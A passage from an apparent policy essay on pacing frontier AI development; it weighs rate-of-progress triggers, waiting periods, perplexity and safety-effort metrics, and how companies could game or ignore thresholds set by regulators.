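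Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment and postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughably short. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach an extremely dangerous level. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, compared with 12 to 18 months for six waits under the proposed law.

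Even those totals are too high, because staff continue their research with the previous model during the wait. Suppose a new model arrives every 60 days and makes research 10% faster than the last one did. A 14-day wait then lowers the average speed of research by about 2%, and a 60-day wait by about 9%. A waiting period slows research substantially only if each new model is a large improvement. The wait would be most needed in that case, but it does little to reduce the current pace.

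In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks it falls far short. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe, which no measurement of the rate of AI progress can settle.

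### What someone would have to measure

A limit on the rate needs a measure that companies can't easily dispute. If a regulator allowed 15 index points a year, an error of 3 points in one model's score would equal more than two months of permitted progress, and could wrongly block or allow a release.

OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word of text it hasn't seen. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the company published its own figures and asked others to do the same. Perplexity is inexpensive to measure, and a regulator wouldn't need a new test each time models mastered the old one. But it describes a model after pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns from a huge amount of text. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning after that stage, so a company could improve its models quickly while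 holding their perplexity steady.

Checking compliance with the waiting period requires knowing when a company finished training a model and what its staff then used it for, and no score measures either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knows both, and that the company also decides which projects count as exempt safety work. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date of the postponed training run. Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month to protect its models from theft. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so even this critic believes there was some delay.

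Any rule that lets capabilities advance only as fast as safety also needs a measure of safety. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes a checkpoint system in which a company whose model reached a capability threshold would have to show that the model had specific safety properties. Effort on safety is much easier to measure than results. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety work, a figure the company calls conservative. That share could double without making any model safer. Anthropic has asked other companies to publish similar measurements, but concedes that there is no standard method.

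### Late, mistaken and easily moved

Triggers based on a rate tend to go off late, because a measured speed-up reflects the research that produced the latest model, while the danger comes from how that model will affect the next round of research. Anterola and colleagues agree that this is a reason to treat their threshold as a minimum. A quicker trigger would produce more false alarms. In Epoch AI's simulations, detecting a doubling within about three months meant an average false alarm rate of 38%.

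A company can also avoid crossing a threshold by changing its release dates. Mythos Preview's speed-up of 2.7 came from 16 points gained in 134 days. If Anthropic had published the same score two months later, the same formula would have given 1.8. Anterola and colleagues would rather count from the day a company can first use a model internally, but that day is often not public. They suggest audits if companies start delaying releases to stay under a threshold. A company that builds its own index, as Anthropic does, could also choose favourable benchmarks.

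A company also isn't bound to keep a threshold it wrote. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, its developer will move the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically under the threshold. In both cases the company's judgment decides, so the threshold gives little assurance to anyone who doesn't already trust the company.

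These problems matter less when crossing a threshold has mild consequences. If a measured doubling leads only to an audit, a false alarm wastes some staff time. If the doubling stops a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars, the company will fight every measurement, and a regulator may act too late.

### A use for both

The different triggers go off in different circumstances:

| What happens | Pace doubles | AI can replace a company's researchers | Test for hacking skill |
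|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stays at 15 points a year for a decade | Never triggered | Triggered if AI gets there | Triggered when the skill appears |
| Pace doubles while models are still weak | Triggered | Not yet | Not yet |
| One model leaps ahead at hacking alone | Not triggered | Not triggered | Triggered |

The best reason not to rely on a rate alone is the case in the top row, where AI can reach automated research through steady progress and a rule triggered by a doubling of the rate would never apply. The rate is still worth watching, and the middle row shows the best reason why. A doubling warns regulators while they still have time to prepare, which the arrival itself cannot do.

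A sensible rule could therefore use the rate for decisions that are easy to reverse, namely how often to test models, when a company must report to a regulator, and when outside evaluators get fuller access. More drastic measures, such as blocking a release, could depend on tests of particular dangerous skills. Obligations that make little sense earlier could begin at a milestone, which the rule could define without mentioning AGI. For instance, once a model can replace a company's researchers, people might have to approve each new generation before it starts work on the next.

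Such a rule still requires someone outside the company to see the scores of unreleased models and to know when the company finished training them. Amodei's template for this is banking, where supervisors inspect a bank's private books without publishing them. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic came fairly close to this, but it covered no other company, and Anthropic could choose what to withhold.
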